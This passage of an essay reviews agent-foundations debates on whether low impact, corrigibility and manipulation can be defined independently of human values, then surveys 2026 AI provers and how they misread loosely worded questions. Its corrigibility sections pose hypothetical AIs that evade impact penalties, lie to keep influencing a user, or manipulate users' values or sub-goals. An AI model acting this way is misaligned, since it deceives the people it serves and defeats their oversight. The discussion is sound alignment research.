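| Agency | Yes | Disputed | No | Someone has to draw a boundary around the system, unless the world already contains one |
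| Goals | Yes | Disputed | Only to find out what a person wants | General assumptions may be enough to predict an AI, but they don't separate a person's wishes from their mistakes |
| Corrigibility | Yes | Yes | Disputed | "Request" and "shut down" are human categories, and "manipulate" may also involve values |
| Low impact | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Some changes must count as large, and some consequences of the task must be allowed |
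| Human values | Yes | Yes | Yes | The definition has to pick out what people care about |

Every concept needs the first kind of knowledge until its statement is exact, so the disagreements are about the other two columns.

### Low impact

Researchers had good reason to hope to define low impact without mentioning values. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a reference site about alignment, describes an AI that has to paint all cars pink. We don't want it to use self-replicating nanomachines that keep spreading after the cars are painted. To list every bad effect in advance, we would have to know what people consider bad. But "any large effect" may be simpler to define than "any bad effect", because it includes everything people care about along with a lot that they don't. Similarly, a library of every possible book takes less information to describe than a library that holds one particular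 book.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general definition of this kind. They wanted a powerful AI to leave most of the world alone even if its makers had given it a dangerous goal.

An obvious measure of impact is the expected distance between the world after the AI's plan and the world in which it did nothing. However, weather is chaotic, so any movement eventually changes the whole atmosphere. Suppose every plan therefore gets the maximum penalty of 5. A careful plan worth 10 then scores 5 and a reckless one worth 12 scores 7, so the AI chooses the reckless one, just as it would have without a penalty. An AI with a crude model of the world wouldn't notice these effects and might behave well throughout its training, but the penalty would stop working when the AI learned more physics.

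If an AI cures cancer, the measure also rewards it for killing enough people to keep the death rate constant. Armstrong noticed another way to evade the measure, which works if a second AI will do the job whenever the first does nothing. The first can then do whatever the second would have done, and its measured impact will be almost zero.

These are faults in a formula, and someone may find a better one. It is harder to decide which consequences of the task itself to allow. When the cars turn pink, their owners will notice, and an AI that tries to minimise its effects might stop them from seeing. If we exempt everything that follows from the paint, we also exempt the nanomachines. People can easily tell these cases apart because they mind only the second, but that distinction relies on values. Arbital considers a value-neutral rule that allows only the typical consequences of a task. Almost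 any way of painting a car pink leads its owner to notice, while very few ways fill the world with nanomachines. But if the task is to shut down a nuclear power station, we want the AI to take more care than usual about radioactivity, whatever the typical result is.

Armstrong later came to think that no general definition of low impact was possible. He imagined an AI that can only turn on a green, red or blue light or start a nuclear war. Nobody would call it a low-impact AI. He then replaced the war with a yellow light. Some utility function treats yellow lights as astronomically bad, and by that standard a war would have had less impact. A measure that has to work for every utility function must work for this one too. We can reject this utility function as stupid, but then we are using a view about which utility functions are reasonable.

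Some researchers replied that theorems about every possible function rarely matter in practice, because real problems have structure, and that an AI that had learned this structure would have no use for such a function. This is partly right. Armstrong conceded that the missing information is much less than a full account of human values. People with opposed moral and political views agree that a robot should not smash vases and need not worry about air currents. Low impact therefore seems to need some information about values, but perhaps only the part that nearly everyone shares. Arbital suggests that the AI could use even less by listing a plan's effects from largest to smallest and asking its operators about the large ones. The measure would then have to find the effects but not judge them.

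### The billionaire's valet

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argues that corrigibility has the same problem. He takes the word to mean roughly that an AI helps its user and keeps the user in control. In his example, an ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. That is clearly manipulation, and a representative selection seems to avoid it.

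But suppose the billionaire says that he cares only about kindness, while the valet knows that he also likes flattery and could gently coax him into admitting it. It is unclear whether the valet should coax him, or should choose photographs that show flattery if the coaxing fails. Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is wrong about what he was like then. The valet can't keep both the present man and the earlier one in control. Finally, suppose the billionaire wants to give to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. His ideas are so vague that the valet could lead him to several quite different answers, all consistent with what he already believes.

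Armstrong considers defining corrigibility by the methods an AI may use, with lies, threats and slanted information forbidden. He thinks an AI could learn such a list from examples. But if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation, it wouldn't need the forbidden methods. He therefore thinks we must define corrigibility by outcomes, comparing what the person ends up believing and valuing with some ideal outcome. An AI that knew the ideal would have largely worked out human values, and could then pursue them directly.

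Such a definition would also need more than observation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. If a conversation leads a person to drink more tea, no rule based only on behaviour can determine whether the conversation helped or harmed them.

Paul Christiano, whose own plans for safe AI relied on corrigibility, replied that we could look at what the AI is trying to do. He would ask it what it wanted to achieve in the conversation. If it answered that it wanted him to believe X, he would tell it to stop influencing him in ways he didn't endorse. An AI that wanted to continue would have to lie, and then tell more lies to support the first as he questioned it further. He thought this left no borderline cases between a corrigible AI and one constructing an elaborate deception.

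Armstrong answered that the valet could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will. The researcher Wei Dai described a harder case, in which an honest AI has a biased understanding of moral philosophy. It offers to explain the arguments for and against some value, answers every question truthfully, and presents the arguments so clearly that the user adopts the wrong value. Christiano agreed that this could happen. He wanted the AI to change the user's values only in ways the user wants, and regarded the remaining risk of moral error as a separate problem. Wei Dai objected that many users have little idea how they want their values to change, so the AI's habits would largely determine how they change.

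Christiano's answer does make the definition depend less on values. It needs an account of what an AI is trying to do, which may require only general assumptions when the account is used for prediction. The AI can get the rest by asking the user, but only if the user has an answer, and in the charity example the billionaire doesn't have one yet.

### Counsel and manipulation

Byrnes (2026) concentrates on that case in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of AI that might resemble the human brain, and wants to give such an AI a robust motive not to manipulate people. To do that, he needs a principled distinction between changing someone's goals in a good way, which he calls counsel, and changing them in a bad way, but he doubts that one exists.

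His explanation starts with how people think about free will. When we can't predict what an animal or a person will do in detail but can predict where they will end up, we say that they want that result. We also tend to treat the wanting as uncaused. Suppose Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We trace the event back past Ahmed's decision to Bob's, and say that Bob manipulated him. But Bob's decision, like any other, also had causes, so where we stop depends on how we think. The better an AI could predict people, the less reason it would have to stop where we do. People also call something "influence" rather than "manipulation" when they approve of it, as in the title of the famous book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.

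One commenter points out that we can describe Bob's trick without referring to free will. Bob told Ahmed something false, and Ahmed believed it and acted on it in a way that served Bob's preferences. These are ordinary claims about beliefs, preferences and causes, and they would remain true if every decision had a cause. Byrnes replied that he meant the passage on free will mainly to make readers open to the possibility that no definition exists, and that his case rests on his review of earlier attempts to find one. The review is the better argument, because the commenter's description covers only deception, and a person can change someone's goals without saying anything false, as the valet could.

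The review begins with Max Harms's suggestion that we compare what a person values after talking to the AI with what they would have valued if the AI had done nothing, and penalise any difference. This discourages good counsel as well as manipulation, as Harms himself had said. Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied in the comments by distinguishing a person's plans from the values behind them. He had once learned while driving home that an accident had closed the road, so he took another route. The news changed his plan but not what he cared about. By contrast, an AI that told him intense stories about the suffering of pigs could change how much he cared about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he may have overstated his objection, but said he had no idea how to build a motive that depends on this distinction. The distinction is useful because it narrows the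 problem, but it doesn't solve it, since some people would be grateful to have learned about the pigs.

Abram Demski had proposed that we recognise an agent when we can predict its results better than its actions. This doesn't help with manipulation. If an AI brainwashed you into wanting paperclips and you then made them by clever means, you would still count as an agent. In reply, Demski offered a different concept, legitimacy, based on a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. The principle says that if you learned you would think rain 70% likely tomorrow, you should think it 70% likely today. This makes sense if you expect evidence to change your mind, but not if you expect to be drunk. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if the person would defer to its result in this way. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't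 accept that change as legitimate. The definition can be exact because it leaves the judgment of each change to the person. But Demski expects what makes a change legitimate to be complex "in the same way that human value is complex", which concedes most of the point that the concept depends on what people value.

Another idea is that an AI may inform people as long as it has no preference about what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this fits our intuitions well, but he rejects it because he wants AI to explain surprising and important facts, and doubts that anyone can do that without caring whether the listener understands. A commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the arguments without aiming for them to accept the conclusion. This seems the most promising fix in the thread, but it doesn't help when there is more to explain than anyone has time to hear. The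 AI must then choose what to leave out, as the valet did with the albums, and its choice would influence what people end up wanting even if it had no preference about that.

The remaining proposals do worse. Impact measures don't distinguish good advice from manipulation, because both have large effects on a person's goals. Game theory usually assumes that goals are fixed. An AI could learn from examples which conversations people approve of, but then it would be using human judgment in place of a definition. Byrnes fears that an AI with a strong goal of its own would gradually change that judgment while regarding each step as helpful advice. His "current guess" is that manipulation, corrigibility and empowerment have no true names, or at least none that would be useful in alignment.

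This is a careful guess, but a list of failed attempts is only modest evidence that something is impossible. Before 1936, someone could have made a similar list of failed attempts to define computation. The attempts here fail at the same point, which is more telling. They work reasonably well for a person whose goals are settled, but fail when the person is still deciding what to want.

### Concepts that refer to the mind that uses them

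Eliezer Yudkowsky has a different reason to doubt that an AI would share these concepts. In a 2024 exchange with Wentworth, he expected an AI's concepts to match ours fairly well when they are used only to predict nature. It would probably have a distinct concept of an electron, for example. He expected a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", which for people has to do with effort. A machine might have no such thing as effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. He thinks corrigibility and human values are both heavily reflective.

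Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility may not require a full account of human values. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* suggests that it might have a compact core, which would be the same if aliens were building a corrigible AI or if one AI were building another. The builder knows that it may have made mistakes it can't describe in advance, and wants the new machine to allow for them. But he thinks an AI would be unlikely to learn this core from labelled examples, because deferring to others goes against how a goal-directed mind normally works. He and Armstrong therefore disagree about whether corrigibility can be defined without values, although both expect that making an AI corrigible will be hard.

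Wentworth replied about a year and a half later that, to predict people, an AI may well need to represent what they find easy to understand, even if it never applies that notion to itself. He also doubted that corrigibility is really reflective. Yudkowsky identifies it reflectively, by asking how an AI would want its own creation to behave, but that behaviour may have a more direct description.

### Natural abstractions

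Wentworth's confidence comes from his work on natural abstractions. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he hypothesizes that the physical world has a class of abstractions that many different minds would converge on, and that human concepts mostly belong to it. He also hypothesizes that these abstractions mostly consist of the information about one part of the world that still matters far away.

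He had proved a result about the last part, which he calls the telephone theorem after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. It states that in a world where things affect only their neighbours, information matters at a great distance only if practically none of it is lost along the way. For example, suppose each player passes on a yes or no and gets it wrong 1% of the time. After 100 players, the answer is right with a probability of 57%, and after 500 it is no better than a coin toss. Similarly, a water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but most of the information about what they do is lost in noise within a short distance. An observer across the room receives little more than the bottle's position and orientation, which take six numbers to describe.

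The hypothesis would explain how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and a rule for recognising apples could classify each one separately. A child who considered all such rules would need a labelled example of every image, but children learn "apple" from one or two. They must already expect words to refer to a small class of things.

Since the interview, Wentworth and David Lorell have given a definition that makes it easier to see why different minds would agree. Suppose two people each record thousands of tosses of the same bent coin. Once you know the coin's bias, one record gives you no further information about the other. You can also work out the bias almost exactly from either record alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

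Now suppose one mind uses a variable A with the first property, and another mind uses a variable B with the second. Then A determines B. The proof is short if we treat the properties as exact:

1. Given A, the two records are independent of each other.
2. We can calculate B from the first record alone, and also from the second record alone.
3. So, given A, B is independent of itself. Only something with a single possible value is independent of itself, so A fixes the value of B.

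If both variables have both properties, each mind can translate its concept into the other's. The proof doesn't mention people or what either mind wants, so such a concept would belong in the "No" columns of the table.

The theorem assumes that the two minds make the same predictions about the records and divide the world into the same parts, and that a variable with both properties exists. It doesn't show that a trained AI would use such a variable where one exists. In a detailed 2023 review of Wentworth's earlier theorems, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner criticised this kind of gap. They found that several central claims of the hypothesis lacked theoretical support, that the work was often imprecise, and that it included few experiments.

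Wentworth had acknowledged some of these gaps. When asked which minds would converge, he told AXRP that the mathematics did not address this yet. He also said that his framework could not handle mathematical concepts such as a group. This is awkward for agent foundations because he considers agency, like information, a mathematical abstraction, unlike water bottles. If he is right, defining agency should require no data about people, but in 2022 his theory did not cover abstractions of that kind.

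The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked about whales, which people used to call fish. Wentworth replied that natural concepts are clusters with fuzzy edges, and that whales are near the edge of two of them. He said a better sign of an unnatural concept would be that people constantly confused each other when they used the word. By this standard, "manipulation" looks rather unnatural. In the thread under Byrnes's post, one participant thought that consent separates therapy from manipulation, and another answered that a fair number of people consent to therapy and later feel that the therapist manipulated them. Still, nobody in the thread doubted that Bob had manipulated Ahmed, so the concept may have clear central cases and many borderline ones.

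Natural abstractions could also help with values, because people mostly care about things like trees and trousers rather than quantum fields. A theory of abstraction would greatly shorten the list of things they might care about. But thyroid hormone and serotonin would both be on that list, and the theory would not determine which one matters to a patient. If the hypothesis is true, it mainly removes these concepts' dependence on people's categories and leaves much of their dependence on people's values.

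### Planners inside planners

In the comments on Byrnes's post, Wentworth argued that corrigibility itself may be a natural abstraction. A general way to solve problems is to divide each one into smaller problems and pass these to further copies of the same problem-solver. A copy working on subgoal A could often make faster progress by overwriting the subgoal of a copy working on B, so that both worked on A. If copies did this freely, the system would be bad at solving anything complicated, so any effective mind built this way must stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth expects such minds to be possible and guesses that they would tend to find the same solution. He admits that the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", because it gives reason to think that a definition exists without providing one.

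Byrnes tested it on an example in which you want to look nice tonight, but the only way to dry your wool jumper in ten minutes is a very hot dryer, which would shrink it. The part of you working on the drying doesn't respond by deleting your wish to look nice. Byrnes's explanation is that the mind doesn't have separate parts of this kind. Your larger goal stays active while you work on the drying, much as the rest of a large painting affects how you interpret the corner you are looking at. The lesson for AI would then be the familiar one that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind.

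Wentworth answered that the drying planner could take over more of your attention instead of deleting the other goal. People often become absorbed in a subgoal this way and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said that people later notice the failure and learn from it. Another commenter defended Wentworth's point without assuming separate parts. When you need to buy food, you may set yourself a reminder, but you don't consider making yourself vomit so that you'll be hungrier and buy more. We lack a good account of what keeps your methods in line with your other goals.

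So Byrnes's reply doesn't resolve the puzzle, but another comment reveals a gap in the argument. A planner that works out a trip to the shop may have actions such as "turn left at the light" but none such as "make myself want only to go to the shop". It doesn't manipulate the rest of the mind because it can't. Similarly, the operating system on an ordinary computer prevents one program from overwriting another's memory, and neither program needs a concept of respect. So minds made of planners must have some protection, but it could be a restriction on actions, a shared reward, or correction after the fact. None of these requires a definition of manipulation, and a restriction on actions would not work for an AI that talks freely with people.

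Unlike a person, a planner that receives a subgoal from above serves a larger goal that is already fixed. It gives good advice if it reports that the dryer will shrink the jumper, but it would be manipulating the larger system if it changed the goal. The two are easy to tell apart because any change to the goal counts as bad. Byrnes makes the same objection to Jacob Cannell's idea that an AI could learn how to protect human power by drawing on how it protects its own. An AI that wants paperclips has a simple reason to keep its goal, and it lacks the uncertainty of a person who is still working out what to want.

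The sub-planner argument therefore gives some support to a core of corrigibility that is the same for any builder with settled goals. The formal work on shutdown already fits this description, since utility indifference and Thornley's neutrality refer to buttons, probabilities and the length of a run, and would work equally well for a non-human builder with an off switch. For people with unsettled goals, Armstrong and Byrnes have the better case, and any definition will probably need a part to be filled in by the person's own judgment about how they wish to change.

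### Evidence that would decide between the sides

Experiments could address several of these disagreements. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that AI systems with different designs and training data will develop matching internal variables. A useful comparison would include systems trained on games or simulated physics, with almost no data about people. If these systems reliably represented some parts of their world as pursuing goals, and drew the boundaries roughly where we do, then "agent" would not depend on human categories. If only systems trained on human writing did so, the concept would probably have come from us. Agreement between today's language models is weak evidence for the hypothesis because they all learn from much the same text.

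Researchers could test the sub-planner argument on groups of AI agents that pass tasks to each other. They would train the agents to work together without interference, then give them new partners and new ways to influence those partners, such as persuasion. If the agents still left their partners' goals alone, they might have learned something general, and interpretability tools could help identify what. If they started to interfere once they had these new means, then only the restrictions had protected the group.

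Researchers could ask people to judge whether a speaker is being manipulative in conversations where the speaker changes the listener's mind without saying anything false. For each transcript, they would vary only what they told the judges about the listener's deeper wishes. If the judgments stayed the same, there would be a concept of manipulation that depends on methods, and someone could try to define it. If the judgments changed, the concept would depend on values in the sense of the table. Researchers could also check Armstrong's claim that people agree much more about low impact and corrigibility than about morality by asking people with very different moral views to judge the same plans.

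Experiments of this kind can't rule out a definition that doesn't depend on values. Such a definition would be convincing if it gave acceptable answers for the billionaire in each of his moods and for an alien principal whose wishes no human shares.

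## What AI provers do when the question is not fixed

Researchers looking for such a definition can now use very strong provers. But the provers' most famous results all settle questions that people had stated exactly beforehand. There is less evidence about what provers do with a loosely worded question, and most of it comes from ordinary mathematics.

### Results on exact questions

OpenAI announced two of the famous results on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how sharply waves can focus. That conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a region can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it.

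The models had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set so that they meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least cⁿ steps on the hardest lists, for some fixed c above 1. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any such cⁿ.

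In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter of a certain function lie on one line. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that all the steps were valid.

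People had written the definitions long before the AI provers started. Riemann could ask where his function is zero only after extending it to complex numbers. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi turned a general impression that 3-SAT is hard into an exact hypothesis.

Provers still fail on most of the open problems people give them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 problems in OpenAI's release of 6 October. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%, or 6% counting only those it listed as fully solved. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, an agent-foundations researcher could afford to submit every exact question they had. The success rate for those questions might also be higher, since the definitions of agency and corrigibility described so far mostly led to short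 proofs.

### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

A prover might have to invent a concept to settle an exact question, and would then be doing some of the work that is hard in agent foundations. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March 2026 Terence Tao thought a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. So far the evidence favours new connections.

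The clearest case is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which was among OpenAI's October results. It is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that allows zeros off Riemann's line but keeps them a fixed distance from the edge of the strip containing them. Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. Number theorists have since worked through OpenAI's proof and found only unexpected links between old concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Alexander Dunn, who had helped develop some of the proof's techniques, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

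Henry Yuen had a similar reaction to one of ten results from OpenAI's unreleased model Astra, which the company released in August. The result concerns how fast two players who share quantum particles lose their chance of winning every copy of a game when they play many copies at once. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016. In comments reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen writes that the proof starts where his own paper stopped and continues with tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know. He thought he might check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach.

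Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, wrote in *About FrontierMath* that even the most impressive AI contributions up to July had applied known techniques. It considers that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step beyond that.

A new mathematical object is also different from a new concept. In August, Alpöge and Claude found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, answering a question Heinz Hopf asked in 1947. Such a structure covers the sphere with overlapping pieces and labels the points of each piece with three complex numbers, so that the labels fit together smoothly where the pieces overlap. Hopf's contemporaries already had this definition but lacked an example. The example may still lead to new concepts. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that Phillip Engel, who wrote a clearer version of the argument, expects mathematicians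 to generalise it into a "little bit of a zoo".

The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes from the letter in which Alpöge announced it. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes several times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 can vanish at most 100 times in total, so if it vanishes ten times at each solution, there are at most ten solutions.

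Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times over. Alpöge compares looking for one to trying to differentiate a whole number. He writes that he planned to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, each imitating one repetition of the vanishing.

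This step looks a lot like finding a definition, since asking what should count as repeated vanishing among whole numbers resembles asking what should count as a goal in a neural network. But Claude's proposal only had to make the proof work, which a computer could check, so nobody had to compare it with an intuition about what repeated vanishing ought to mean. A definition of "goal" has no single target theorem that would show it was right.

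Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to map the Lean proof onto 35 fields of mathematics. Its steps are spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than in any of the four other proofs he mapped, and 29% of the links between steps connect different fields. He reports that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. His map is consistent with a wide search through existing knowledge, but it can't rule out a new concept, because he assigned every file to an existing field, including any that might have contained one.

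Mathematicians will know more when they have read the proof, since a useful concept could sit unnoticed in its 17 million lines. Cauchy's readers had his flawed proof about continuous functions for 26 years before Seidel found the concept of uniform convergence in it. OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

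De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should ask more of a proof than correctness. They think a proof is something people can understand and share, and that the AI's proof gives people no insight. That is a poor reason to doubt the theorem, since the computer checked the steps. But their complaint about understanding applies even more strongly to agent foundations, where researchers want to become less confused about what a goal is. A theorem about goals that nobody could follow would leave them just as confused.

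### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, often in a sentence or two, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. In December 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind tried to solve 700 that the site listed as open. They used Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. Automatic checks removed most of the answers, and mathematicians were able to grade 200 of the rest as right or wrong.

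Of the 200 answers, 137 were judged fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 200, or 6.5%, were "meaningfully correct", a figure that *LeanMarathon* (2026) also cites. The other 50, about four out of five of the valid proofs, proved something Erdős had not meant to ask, and often something trivial, because the wording allowed it.

Of the 13, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five apparently new solutions and eight that Aletheia found in existing papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts four problems that Aletheia solved by itself.

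Aletheia could have produced the reported numbers even if it misread only 7% of the questions rather than four out of five. Suppose 50 of the 700 problems have a careless reading that is easy to prove, and the agent proves that reading for all 50. Suppose it also proves 2% of the other 650, which is 13. A stronger prover that read no better but solved half of the other 650 would produce the same 50 bad answers along with 325 good ones, and misreadings would then seem like a minor problem.

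Provers have improved a great deal since December 2025, and this alone has probably reduced their share of misreadings on Erdős problems. Agent foundations would benefit less, because most of its questions are loosely worded and easy readings would make up a larger part of the total.

Problem 728 on the site is a good example of how a question gets fixed. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. Both a and b must be larger than a certain fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of the logarithm of n.

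As the site stated it, the problem has an easy solution, a = b = n. Then a! × b! and n! × (a + b − n)! both equal n! × n!, so one divides the other, and a + b exceeds n by n, which for large n is far more than any fixed multiple of log n. Erdős clearly wanted something else. The site left out two conditions, that the fraction should be small and that a + b should exceed n by no more than some larger multiple of log n. The second condition excludes the easy solution. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a collection of open problems translated into Lean, lists the omission as an error in the source.

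The collection's first Lean version had the same gap, so Lean would have accepted an easy solution as a complete answer to an open Erdős problem.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a case in which people clarified the question partway through. A mathematics enthusiast named Barreto used AI to obtain a proof of one version of the problem, but it wasn't clear whether that was the intended version. Participants in the site's forum then worked out which version was intended. On 5 January 2026 Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could strengthen its argument to cover that version, and it could. Problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognised as solved by AI alone, with no earlier solution in the literature, although people had decided what the AI should prove.

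The forum's participants could see that something was missing without knowing much about Erdős, because a famous problem-poser is unlikely to have published a question with a one-line answer. A prover could apply the same test by treating a very short solution to a supposedly hard problem as a sign that it has misread the question. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of difficult problems for testing AI, used a related rule. When a problem had several readings, it used the one that best captured the problem's "spirit", which was usually the hardest.

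A prover could follow the rule "take the hardest reading" without understanding the person who asked the question. The rule works fairly well for Erdős's problems, because he chose them largely for their difficulty. It would work badly in agent foundations, where the hardest reading of the tiling question required strict proof. The field later gave up that requirement for probabilistic versions that are easier to satisfy and more relevant.

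Translating problems into Lean makes these errors harder to notice because people trust the result more. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's October results, or about 156 results. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Comparing two statements is far less work than reading a long proof, but someone who understands the problem has to do it. For "agent" or "manipulation", there is no agreed definition to compare the Lean version with.

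### Tests in which people fix the question first

First Proof, a benchmark of unpublished research problems, was designed to avoid misreadings. For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues asked each contributor for a problem they had already solved in at most eight pages. The contributors then tried their problems on several models, partly to check that a model could understand the question. They discarded two problems at this stage because the answers followed quickly from published work.

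The four systems produced 39 of the 40 expected answers, with one missing because of a technical fault. At least two expert referees graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems had an acceptable solution. The best answers to two others needed major revision, and no system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry.

The systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. One problem's author had already published a solution to a similar problem, and three systems solved the new one by translating the old proof without citing it. One system produced a more original result, solving a problem about randomly disturbed equations with a method that was not used in the human solution and that impressed the referees.

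The referees repeatedly complained that the answers covered routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones. Some answers called a key claim standard without giving a reason, or cited papers that didn't contain it. This fault is worse in a prover that tests definitions than in one that only has to settle a conjecture, because a missing concept can be hidden in the step that everyone passes over, as it was in Cauchy's proof. Formal proofs avoid this fault because a checker won't accept a skipped step, but a reader may still be unable to tell which of a million steps was the important one.

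Daniel Litt noticed a related pattern in the first batch of ten problems, from February 2026. By his estimate, AI systems together had solved six to eight of them. Bessis quotes his observation that the human authors often invented objects and terms for what they were doing, while the models "usually just plow ahead". Models have become much stronger since February, but the Riemann proof suggests that they can now get very far this way.

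To test whether AI can choose the question, researchers would have to give a system an informal problem, have it write an exact version, and have experts judge that version before anyone tried to prove it. They could build such a test from history, using a model trained only on texts from before some definition existed. For instance, they could give it Shannon's informal question about measuring information and see whether it found entropy. It would be difficult to find enough old text to train a capable model.

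### Definitions and open problems written with AI

Physicist Nathaniel Craig has used AI for a task closer to agent foundations. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, from November 2026, he describes working with GPT-6 Astra on a candidate definition of the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles and three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions are extremely accurate, but physicists get many of them from approximations and have lacked a complete definition of the theory itself.

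One way to define such a theory is to replace continuous space with a grid of points, called a lattice. But one of the forces acts only on left-handed particles, and simple lattice versions produce unwanted right-handed partners for them. Astra helped turn an idea for avoiding this problem into a detailed construction and proof.

The Standard Model example shows that AI can do useful work on a definition when the requirements are exact. Physicists know in great detail which particles and forces the lattice version has to reproduce, so they can largely determine by calculation whether it is adequate. By contrast, one requirement for a measure of optimisation was that it should be "interesting and not weird". A researcher who wants this kind of help has to replace such phrases with criteria a system can check, and choosing those criteria is most of the work.

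In agent foundations, the evidence is still mostly anecdotal. Wentworth and Lorell had found models almost useless for novel work. They later reported that Claude Fable and Sol were definitely better at tasks earlier models already did fairly well, though they were still testing both models.

While Levine was writing his invitation to mathematicians, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, arranged in eight research agendas. He has released them as a public collection where mathematicians can work on them together, and he describes it as very much a work in progress.

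The collection would have taken a lot of work to produce by hand, and it responds to the request for alignment problems stated in a form mathematicians can use. But its size doesn't show that it is valuable. When a model misreads an Erdős problem, people can ask what Erdős meant, but a problem written by a model has no earlier intention to check against, so the only test is whether a solution would help anyone make an AI safe. A prover could correctly solve an exact, model-written question about "corrigibility" that leaves out everything an operator cares about.

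The collection could help measure this. Specialists could pick fifty of its problems, write down in advance which answers would make them change or abandon a definition, and then submit all fifty to a prover. If many of the answers led them to do so, that would be evidence that s is well above 1, meaning that instant proofs would speed up the rest of the research. It would also show that models can choose questions worth asking. If the prover solved forty and nobody changed a definition, the field would only have more theorems to read.

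### Programs that started from almost nothing

All of these systems learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about what mathematicians find important, so we can't infer from their record what a prover without human models would do. A few older and smaller programs are better evidence, because their makers gave them much less of this information.

The most famous such program is AM (Automated Mathematician), which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis at Stanford in 1976. It began with 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists and equality, but no numbers. It also had about 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts, looking for examples, noticing patterns, and scoring how interesting each concept was. AM always worked next on whatever had the highest score. It could not prove anything, so all its conjectures came from examples.

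AM reached numbers by loosening the definition of equality for lists. Two lists are equal in either of these cases:

1. Both are empty.
2. They have the same first item, and the lists that remain after removing it are equal.

Without the requirement about first items, the test only removes one item at a time from both lists and checks that they run out together. (A, B, C) now matches (X, Y, Z) but not (X, Y). Two lists match if they have the same length, which for finite collections is Cantor's idea of equal size. AM could then represent each length by a list of identical marks, and these lists behave like the whole numbers.

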